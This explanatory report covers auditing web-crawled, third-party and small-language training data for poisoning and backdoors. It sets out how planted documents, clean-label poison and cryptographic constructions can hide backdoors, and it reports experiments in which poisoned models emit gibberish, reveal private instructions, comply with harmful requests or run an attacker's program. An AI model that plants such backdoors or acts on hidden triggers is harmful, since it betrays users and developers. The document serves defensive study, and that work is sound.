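# Auditing third-party and low-resource training data for poisoning and backdoors

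## Training data from third parties and in small languages, and how it can be poisoned

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. Its developer writes almost none of that text. Most of it comes from websites, and the rest from datasets that other groups have published and from people the developer pays or persuades to contribute. Anyone who can slip text into one of these sources has some chance of changing how the model behaves. Auditing for poisoning means looking for text that someone added for that purpose, and it is hardest in languages that nobody on the developer's staff can read.

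A corpus is a collection of text for training a model, and third-party data is the part of it that the model's developer did not produce. A low-resource language, or small language, is one with little digital text and few software tools. A language that is small in this sense may have tens of millions of speakers.

### How web pages become a corpus

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation's public archive of web pages. The foundation releases a new crawl nearly every month, and the October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages. Raw pages are full of menus, advertisements and duplicates, so developers run them through a curation pipeline, a chain of automatic steps that turns a crawl into a corpus.

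*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline in detail. It started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, dropped web addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the readable text from each page's code. A language identification tool then labelled each document, and the pipeline discarded documents whose label had too low a confidence score. Deduplication kept one document from each group of near-identical ones. Quality filters then removed documents using crude measures, such as how often words repeat, how many lines end in punctuation and whether the document contains at least two of the language's most common words. None of these steps checked who wrote a page or whether it was true. The resulting dataset has 5 billion non-English documents in 1,868 pairings of a language with a script.

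Penedo and colleagues also repeated some documents in the training data, up to ten times. They had counted the copies in each group of duplicates, and they gave the most repetitions to the group sizes from which their quality filters had removed the smallest share of documents. In French, the filters removed more of the pages that appeared only once or a huge number of times, so moderately copied pages were repeated most. Developers also often repeat a whole small language's data during training so that the model sees more of it, which they call upsampling. Either practice multiplies whatever an attacker has put into the corpus.

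Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, is a long run over the whole corpus. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The second, fine-tuning, is shorter and uses chosen examples, such as well-written answers to users' questions.

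### Where outside text comes in

The open web gives the most people a way to poison training data, since anyone can publish a page and wait for a crawler to collect it. An attacker can also take over pages already in a dataset. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses and leave users to download the content. NIST warns that if a domain on the list has lapsed, an attacker may be able to buy it and serve new content from the old address.

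Dataset hubs are a second route. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, had more than 100,000 public datasets at the time of *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Many shared datasets are filtered versions of a web crawl. Common Crawl lists several based on its data, from Google's C4 in 2019 to Hugging Face's FineWeb in 2024. A developer who downloads one also takes on the choices of everyone who worked on the data earlier. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from four countries warn that web-scale data cannot be assumed clean.

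Contractors and vendors matter most in fine-tuning, where developers may deliberately gather examples and ratings from many people. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that poisoning fine-tuning data usually takes insider access because most of it is private, whereas poisoning a public web corpus takes none. They also suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly. Hired annotators have insider access, but the company that uses their work often doesn't know them.

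Volunteers also suggest pages to crawl. Common Crawl launched its Web Languages Project in December 2024 to reduce the dominance of English, and invited speakers of other languages to contribute links. These links go into the seed crawl, the list of addresses where the crawler starts. The foundation later asked native speakers to review the contributions in certain languages. For a small language, the contributors and reviewers may be largely the same few people.

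### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A document that an attacker adds for this purpose is a poisoned document. A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only in response to a particular word, phrase, topic or other condition, called the trigger.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute built a harmless backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. One begins with a sensible sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate, followed by the trigger and fragments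 of many languages. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce nonsense after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. In this set-up, 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. Attackers also want the model to perform as well as a clean one on everything else, since a drop in performance would raise suspicion.

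Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as the letters "cf" at the end of a sentence, from triggers that depend on meaning or form, such as a particular sentence structure. An attacker can also select documents by subject, such as all those that discuss politics. An auditor can use ordinary software to search for a string once someone knows or guesses it, but a subject or style has no exact text to match.

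### Four kinds of bad text

An auditor who opens a corpus will mostly find noise that nobody planted. In web-mined corpora for small languages, this includes text in the wrong language, strings of codes and symbols, and leftover text from menus. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) found in *Quality at a Glance* that at least 15 of 205 corpora had no usable text at all. A person can usually recognise noise on sight, even without speaking the language well, but it still makes an audit harder. The gibberish documents from Anthropic's experiment would stand out in a clean collection of English essays but look fairly ordinary among thousands of broken pages.

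Mass propaganda is slanted text, usually from a state or a political movement, that works by volume and needs no trigger. A reader who knows the language and the local politics will often recognise it, although a single article may look like plain news with some facts left out. Repetition across many sites is a better clue, but deduplication removes it unless the pipeline counts the copies, as Penedo and colleagues did. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad ideological bias the least worrying form of tampering because it shows up whenever an evaluator questions the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. That is persuasive where evaluators exist, but in a small language somebody still has to write the questions and judge the answers.

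A planted claim is a specific falsehood, such as one about a medicine, a company or a border, that an attacker puts in a modest number of documents so that the model will repeat it when a user asks about that subject. Because the documents are well written, only someone who knows the facts or looks them up can catch the falsehood, and checking facts takes far longer than glancing at the text.

Whether a reader can spot a triggered backdoor depends on its design. Random tokens after a strange word are obvious to anyone who opens the right document. Clean-label poisoning is much harder to see, because every altered example still carries the answer that a human judge would consider correct. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training examples that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so even a fluent reader could not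 have found an offending sentence.

### Why small languages are harder to check

Few people are available to read and check data in small languages. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, recruited more than eighty annotators to mark the language of web text in 109 language varieties. They offered co-authorship and worked with grassroots research groups around the world, but for many of the languages they found only one volunteer native speaker. Only 12.9% of the lines had a second annotator. If an audit has only one reader for a language, its results depend on that person's honesty and attention.

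The software that sorts text by language is also weak where auditors need it most. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight language identification tools on their web text. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much of a language's text a tool finds with how often its label is right. Counting only the languages each tool claims to cover, the averages ranged from 43.5 to 79.3. GlotLID, the tool used for FineWeb2, scored 93.0 on Bible text but 68.6 on web text, because religious text is nearly all the training material that such tools have had for most small languages.

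Labeling errors are worse between closely related languages. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases for language identification tools, includes the sentence "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") as an example of text that is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Confusing a small language with a larger relative is among the most frequent errors in web corpora, and the difference in size magnifies it. If a tool gives the small language's label to one page in a thousand from a relative with ten million pages, it adds 10,000 foreign pages to a corpus that may have only 1,000 real ones. Penedo and colleagues report that such mislabeled pages sometimes make up more than 90% of a small language's data. They added a filter based on each language's distinctive words to remove these pages, and needed it for roughly a third of their languages.

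Quality tools are also scarcer for small languages. Penedo and colleagues tuned their filters on nine languages and set the thresholds for the others automatically. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers used FineWeb2 data in 1,811 languages but applied further quality and toxicity filtering only to the 20 with the most data. They used the data for the other languages unchanged. This was reasonable because those languages had so little text to spare, but it means that only the earlier, cruder filters screened their data.

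A few sources also supply much of the text. In 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2, about 70%, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This concentration helps an attacker, because a volunteer-edited encyclopedia with few active editors can supply a large part of a model's training text in a language. It also helps an auditor, because a short list of sources is quick to examine. And 642 of the pairs have no more than 100 documents each, few enough for one competent reader to read in full.

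### Where an audit can look

An audit can start by checking who runs the website, who compiled the dataset, who hired the annotators, and whether a domain has recently changed hands. Much of this requires no knowledge of the language. The agencies behind NSA's guidance advise using authoritative sources as far as possible, which is more practical for a bank than for a team gathering every page it can find in a language with few pages. Respectable sources can also contain text written by outsiders, for example in comment sections.

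The obvious place to look for poisoned data is the text itself, either by having people read samples or by using software to search and score it. NIST acknowledges that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed. Its basic tool is the content hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. When a publisher releases hashes with a dataset, a downloader can recompute them and detect any later substitution, including one made through a purchased domain. NSA and its partners add digital signatures and a log that people can add entries to but cannot quietly delete them from. Banerjee and Aarne treat keeping such records and filtering text as one activity, data auditing. The two are worth keeping separate because they fail differently. A file that was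 poisoned before anyone computed its hash will pass every later comparison.

Developers can also check the trained model, the last stage. Testers can question it and study the answers, or analyse its internal numbers for signs of tampering. These tests can reveal the effect of text that every earlier check missed. But a backdoor may stay dormant until somebody happens to supply the trigger, and by this stage the developer has already paid for the training.

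A check for poisoned documents is measured by its recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags. Both measures are needed, since a check that flags everything has perfect recall. In a corpus of one million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a tool with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one in 45 flagged documents would be poisoned. A single reader spending two minutes on each flagged document would need about 340 hours to tell them apart.

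## What sampling and theory say an audit can find

A team with few readers can't read all of a large corpus, so it reads a random sample and hopes to find any poison there. The odds of finding it are simple to calculate and differ greatly between large and small corpora.

### The chance of drawing a poisoned document

Suppose a corpus contains N documents, including k poisoned ones. A document drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − k/N. If a reader draws n documents, the chance that every one is clean is about (1 − k/N)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is therefore about

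1 − (1 − k/N)^n

This is approximate because a reader doesn't put documents back after reading them. Each clean document read slightly raises the chance that the next one is poisoned, but the effect matters only when the sample is a large share of the corpus.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a gibberish experiment with 250 poisoned documents (k = 250). In a corpus of one billion documents, that is one in four million. Someone who reads 4,000 random documents has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the poison. A 95% chance requires reading about 12 million documents, which at two minutes each would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work.

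In a corpus of 50,000 documents, the same 250 poisoned documents make up one in 200. A random sample of about 600 documents then has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and one person can read the sample in 20 hours. Reading the whole corpus would take one person around 1,700 hours, less than a year's work. A small corpus is therefore easier to check in full, if someone can read the language.

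The sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document is about three divided by the poisoned share of the corpus. By the same rule, an auditor who finds nothing in a sample of 4,000 documents can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. At that share, the billion-document corpus could still contain up to 750,000 poisoned documents, and the small one about 37.

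These figures are best cases, because they assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document on sight. A reader who notices only half of them needs to read 1,200 documents from the small corpus instead of 600. If the reader cannot check a planted claim, no sample is large enough to find it. The figures also assume that the attacker needs 250 documents. If ten are enough to plant a falsehood about some obscure subject, a 95% chance of finding at least one in the small corpus requires reading about 13,000 documents, and it may be sensible to read the whole corpus.

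### The same sum for an automatic filter

Software can scan every document, but the number of false alarms grows with the corpus. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones, which is much better than any real filter is likely to do. In the billion-document corpus, it flags about 10 million clean documents, so only one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. In the corpus of 50,000, it flags about 500 clean documents along with the 250, so a third of the flagged documents are poisoned. A reader could check all 750 or so in 25 hours and remove every poisoned one. That is only slightly more work than reading the random sample, which would probably have turned up about three.

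The filter still helps with the large corpus because a reader can sample from the flagged documents. Reading about 120,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. This is a hundredth of the reading that the unfiltered corpus needs, but it would still take one person two years. For the large corpus to have as few flagged documents as the small one, the filter would have to wrongly flag only one clean document in two million.

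### China's sampling rule

In China, developers of public AI services must have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training corpus, and at least 96% of those items must pass. Developers must also run keyword searches and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. These rules are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee.

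The same figures appear in China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, in an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

An item passes if it shows none of 31 listed risks. These include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, trade secrets, defamation and privacy. Two others cover inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical advice. The committee wrote the rule to keep down the amount of illegal and offensive material, and it suits that purpose. If 5% of a corpus were bad, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 bad items, and the corpus would meet the limit of 160 less than 1% of the time. If 3% were bad, it would nearly always pass. The size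 of the corpus hardly affects these odds, so every developer can use the same sample size.

The 4,000 items have a 0.1% chance of including one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion, and a reader who found one could count it among the 160 permitted failures. The machine check would almost certainly include at least one, because a random tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of the 250. But the keyword list is only required to cover the political and discrimination risks, and a strange word followed by gibberish may not match anything on it, however large the sample.

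Small languages fare even worse, because the rule sets no minimum sample for each language. If a language supplies 50,000 of a billion documents, a random sample of 4,000 has about an 80% chance of containing none of them.

The 2025 standard covers backdoors separately. It requires developers to inspect the model for them regularly and deal with any they find, for example by further fine-tuning. The assessor looks for a documented detection method and records of its use. The standard sets no detection rate that the method must reach.

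### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Sampling and filtering both depend on a person or a program recognising poison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that recognising it is impossible in general without some assumption about what clean data looks like or how the attack works.

Researchers tested backdoors in image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered pictures were still correctly labelled, and they were plausible because cats sometimes wear hats. A classifier trained on the unaltered collection also had a backdoor that nobody had planted. It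 answered "tennis ball" when a tennis ball was added to an unrelated picture. An attacker could use that association as easily as the hat, so there is no obvious reason for a tool to flag one and not the other.

The same thing could happen in text. If most pages about a town come from a newspaper hostile to the town's mayor, a model will learn to associate the mayor with negative descriptions, even if nobody intended it.

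The argument rests on such examples and on a comparison with robust statistics, the study of contaminated data. Statisticians can prove that their methods remove contamination when they know the mathematical form of the clean data, and nobody has such a description for photographs. Nor does anyone have one for the web pages of a language. This falls short of a theorem that every detector fails. It does mean that every detector relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption they make:

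- Some defences look for poisoned examples that form a separate cluster in the model's internal numbers. An attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which a hat does not.
- A third group assumes that training on poisoned examples does nothing to improve performance on clean ones. Correctly labelled poison can break that assumption.
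- Defences with mathematical guarantees assume that the patterns a model needs are each common in the data, more common than the attacker's examples. Many useful patterns are rare.

For a small language, that last assumption is the most doubtful of the four, since nearly everything in a small corpus is rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to prefer catching the trigger.

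To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small models per experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They then discarded the 10% of images that scored as most suspicious. In one test with 1.5% of the images poisoned, accuracy on pictures carrying the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 1.5 percentage points. In another test, with 5% poisoned, the method at first failed because each random half of the data already held so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength fell to about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved this, but the researchers knew which images were poisoned and could see that the method had failed.

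Nobody can train 100,000 language models to audit a corpus, and a team with little text will be reluctant to discard a tenth of it. Such a team can instead use knowledge from outside the data to supply the missing assumption. A native speaker who knows that a newspaper closed in 2015 has good reason to distrust its articles from 2024, however ordinary they look.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

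Another approach limits the harm that poisoned examples can do without removing them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote on every new input. A hash of each example's content determines which part it goes into, so an attacker who adds one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

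Suppose eleven classifiers vote nine to two that a message is a scam. Each of the nine that an attacker corrupts narrows the margin by two. After three are corrupted, the vote is still six to five for a scam, but a fourth could overturn it. In general, the answer is safe against a number of added or removed examples equal to half the vote margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. The guarantee holds for any attack within that limit, even if nobody finds the poison.

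It also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger does not already work on a model trained on clean data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). It therefore does not cover a natural backdoor like the tennis ball.

The drawback is that each classifier sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image collections. The last column below shows how many training images could be added or removed while the predictions for at least half of the test images provably stay the same.

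| Training data | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
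| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to learn that classifiers trained on 20 images each can vote accurately as a group. On the harder tasks, splitting the training data further soon made the classifiers so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank too.

This method can guarantee protection against at most half as many poisoned documents as there are classifiers, so withstanding 250 takes at least 500 classifiers, all in agreement. Dividing a corpus of a billion documents among 500 classifiers would give each one two million, but dividing a corpus of 50,000 would give each one only a hundred, far too few to learn a language from. The method is therefore much harder to apply to a small corpus, even though a person could read through one far more easily.

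Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the more clean data a task requires, the smaller the share of poison any defence can tolerate. If the best possible learner needs 10,000 clean examples to get an answer right, no defence would tolerate much more than one poisoned example in 10,000. They proved this for a few simplified tasks, but in general it remains a conjecture.

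If a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, a corpus of 50,000 documents contains it about five times. Roughly five planted documents with a false version are then enough to leave a learner unable to tell which version is right. A corpus of a billion documents with the same mix would contain the fact about 100,000 times.

The limit rises when classifiers learn more from each example. Wang and colleagues doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without losing accuracy, just by changing how they generated altered copies of the training images. Levine and Feizi achieved a stronger guarantee against attackers who can change only the labels. All the classifiers could then learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and with 1,000 classifiers the vote on CIFAR-10 withstood 392 changed labels at 89% accuracy. This could suit a team whose text is trustworthy but whose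 hired annotators may not be. It doesn't suit a web crawl, where attackers may also control the text.

Later work has somewhat reduced the computation the voting method needs and applied it to language models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about each classifier's inner workings to prove stronger guarantees against changed labels, and finds that a few robust classifiers can beat a very large number of weak ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has 20 models vote on each token of an answer. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the examples that teach a model which of two answers people like better. Attacks succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model with one billion parameters, and at most 3% of the time against the vote.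 These rates were measured against one known attack, and the provable guarantees are weaker. The vote also requires training and running 20 models instead of one.

### Undetectable backdoors, and who can plant them

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used cryptography to prove that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells customers a way to alter a few digits of their application so that the model always approves it. People sometimes take this result to mean that auditing is hopeless.

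One backdoor construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check to a finished model, and when an input contains a valid signature, the check sets the model's answer. A tester who can only query the model has no realistic chance of triggering the backdoor, since that would require forging a signature. Someone who can examine the model's internals might notice the added check, because it isn't disguised.

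In another construction, the trainer uses the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that training starts from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the model's parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for simple networks with one hidden layer. They call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the repeated adjustments used to train modern networks.

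In both cases the attacker has to control the training or the finished model. Someone who can only publish web pages or contribute to a dataset controls neither, so the result does not apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, and they point to tools that look for clusters in a model's internal numbers. But Khaddaj and colleagues say a well-informed attacker can evade these tools.

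The result matters more to a small team that downloads someone else's model and trains it further on its own language. The danger is in the downloaded model, so an audit of the team's own text would find nothing wrong. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can modify any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it, though the team would notice that its model had stopped learning.

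Two later papers narrow the result. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer. The program never receives x and y together, so an error tied to that pair has no effect. The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, and no such pattern is known for language.

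*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who control only the training data. Its proof covers poisoning in which the model learns the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on training examples. A defender with as many examples as the model had of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model.

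Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Attacker and defender were both right about 85% to 94% of the time when the secret rule depended on the number in one position. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16, neither did better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

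The defender starts with examples of the trigger, but an auditor with an unread corpus has none. Kaneko tried to solve this problem with software that works backwards from a model's bad output to candidate triggers. When the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, the defender could recover the rule from the resulting examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The software also needed full access to the poisoned model, and the bad output to look for had to be specified in advance.

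## Experiments on how much poison reaches a model and how much it takes

The calculations above assumed 250 poisoned documents because that number was enough in the largest pretraining poisoning experiment as of late 2025. The figure does not account for the curation pipeline, which removes a good deal of planted text before training starts, though mostly by accident.

### A fixed number of documents

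Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, for a total of eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained every version three times.

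The trigger was meant to make the model produce the gibberish described earlier. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so it is low for fluent text and high for random text. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

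With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. The result hardly changed between the smallest and largest models, even though the share of poison was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

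Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show why 100 poisoned documents were not enough. Perplexity after the trigger stays low until a model has trained on between 100 and 250 of them, then jumps. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the jump starts at about 100 to 125 documents. These models reached that point about a quarter of the way through training when the corpus held 500 poisoned documents, and a little after halfway when it held 250. When the corpus held only 100, training ended before a model had processed enough of them to cause the jump.

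So 250 is not a minimum. The researchers tried only three amounts, and the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere between the lower two.

They also tested whether the pattern held for a backdoor that didn't produce gibberish. They continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training, using data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Copies of Pythia from three stages of training learned the backdoor from about the same amount of poison, although one had already been trained on four times as much clean text as another. The backdoor barely affected ordinary performance, and the poisoned model's scores on eight standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the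 clean model's.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour and they trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training.

None of these studies measured how many documents it takes to poison one small language inside a multilingual corpus. The smallest corpus in the main experiment had 6 billion tokens, far more than most small languages have online. If training on one document ten times affects a model as much as training on ten different ones, 25 documents in a language upsampled tenfold could have the same effect as 250. The experiments did not test this, so an auditor of a small corpus should not assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless.

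### Poison in fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They also repeated the switch to German with GPT-3.5-turbo. In that test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whatever the dataset size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

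They fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The exponent shrinks towards zero as β grows, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same runs about as well.

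The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the German test, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training recipe. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

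Fine-tuning data is at least small enough to check by hand. Fifty poisoned examples among 10,000 make up the same share as 250 in the corpus of 50,000 documents, so a random sample of 600 is again enough. If the fifty are among 100,000 examples, the sample has to be about 6,000. Anyone who reads the language can also easily recognise a harmful answer to a harmful request.

### What later training removes

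Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor from pretraining, and developers would like to rely on this. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers, and finally on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, a step called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

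Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect at the end. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third, which needed no trigger, slanted its product comparisons and its answers to factual questions. Some of the fine-tuned models produced gibberish on nearly every prompt with the trigger but wrote as fluently as clean models without it. The gibberish attack still worked when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or about a million tokens, which is a similar order of magnitude to the 420,000 in the later study.

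The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. The 2024 preprint reported that this backdoor did not survive safety training. In the published version, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead say that the models never learned the behaviour, because they could not answer harmful requests coherently even before safety training. The failure is therefore not evidence that safety training removes backdoors.

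Better evidence for removal comes from a small test by Souly and colleagues. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About a hundred such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the examples were aimed at exactly the behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has no way to choose such examples.

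*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Later DPO training on clean data deactivated the backdoor. The clean data covered the same subject as the backdoor, harmful requests.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a much more dangerous backdoor can survive clean training. The researchers studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then trained the models on only clean data using fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a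 task.

Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if it ran the malicious command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text, a company's name in a file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

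Counting the best of 32 tries overstates how reliable the attack is on a single try. A figure of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per try, and a figure of 10.5% with about 0.3%. But an agent in daily use makes far more than 32 tries, and the attacker may need only one to succeed.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody knows whether the rate keeps rising in models hundreds of times larger. The poisoned agents almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean ones on tests of ability. Much of the poison read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter for odd formatting would have missed it.

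This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish attack did. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full 0.1% poisoning rate. An intermediate run with about twenty times as many poisoned documents gave only 0.8%, so the low figures are mostly noise from single runs. The need for more poison helps auditors somewhat. If 0.1% of the documents in a corpus are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, although whoever reads the sample still has to recognise it.

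These results make sense if later training removes only what it addresses. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken a backdoor about harmful requests. An agent's clean training did not address a rule about one company's file paths, so it would have left that rule in place.

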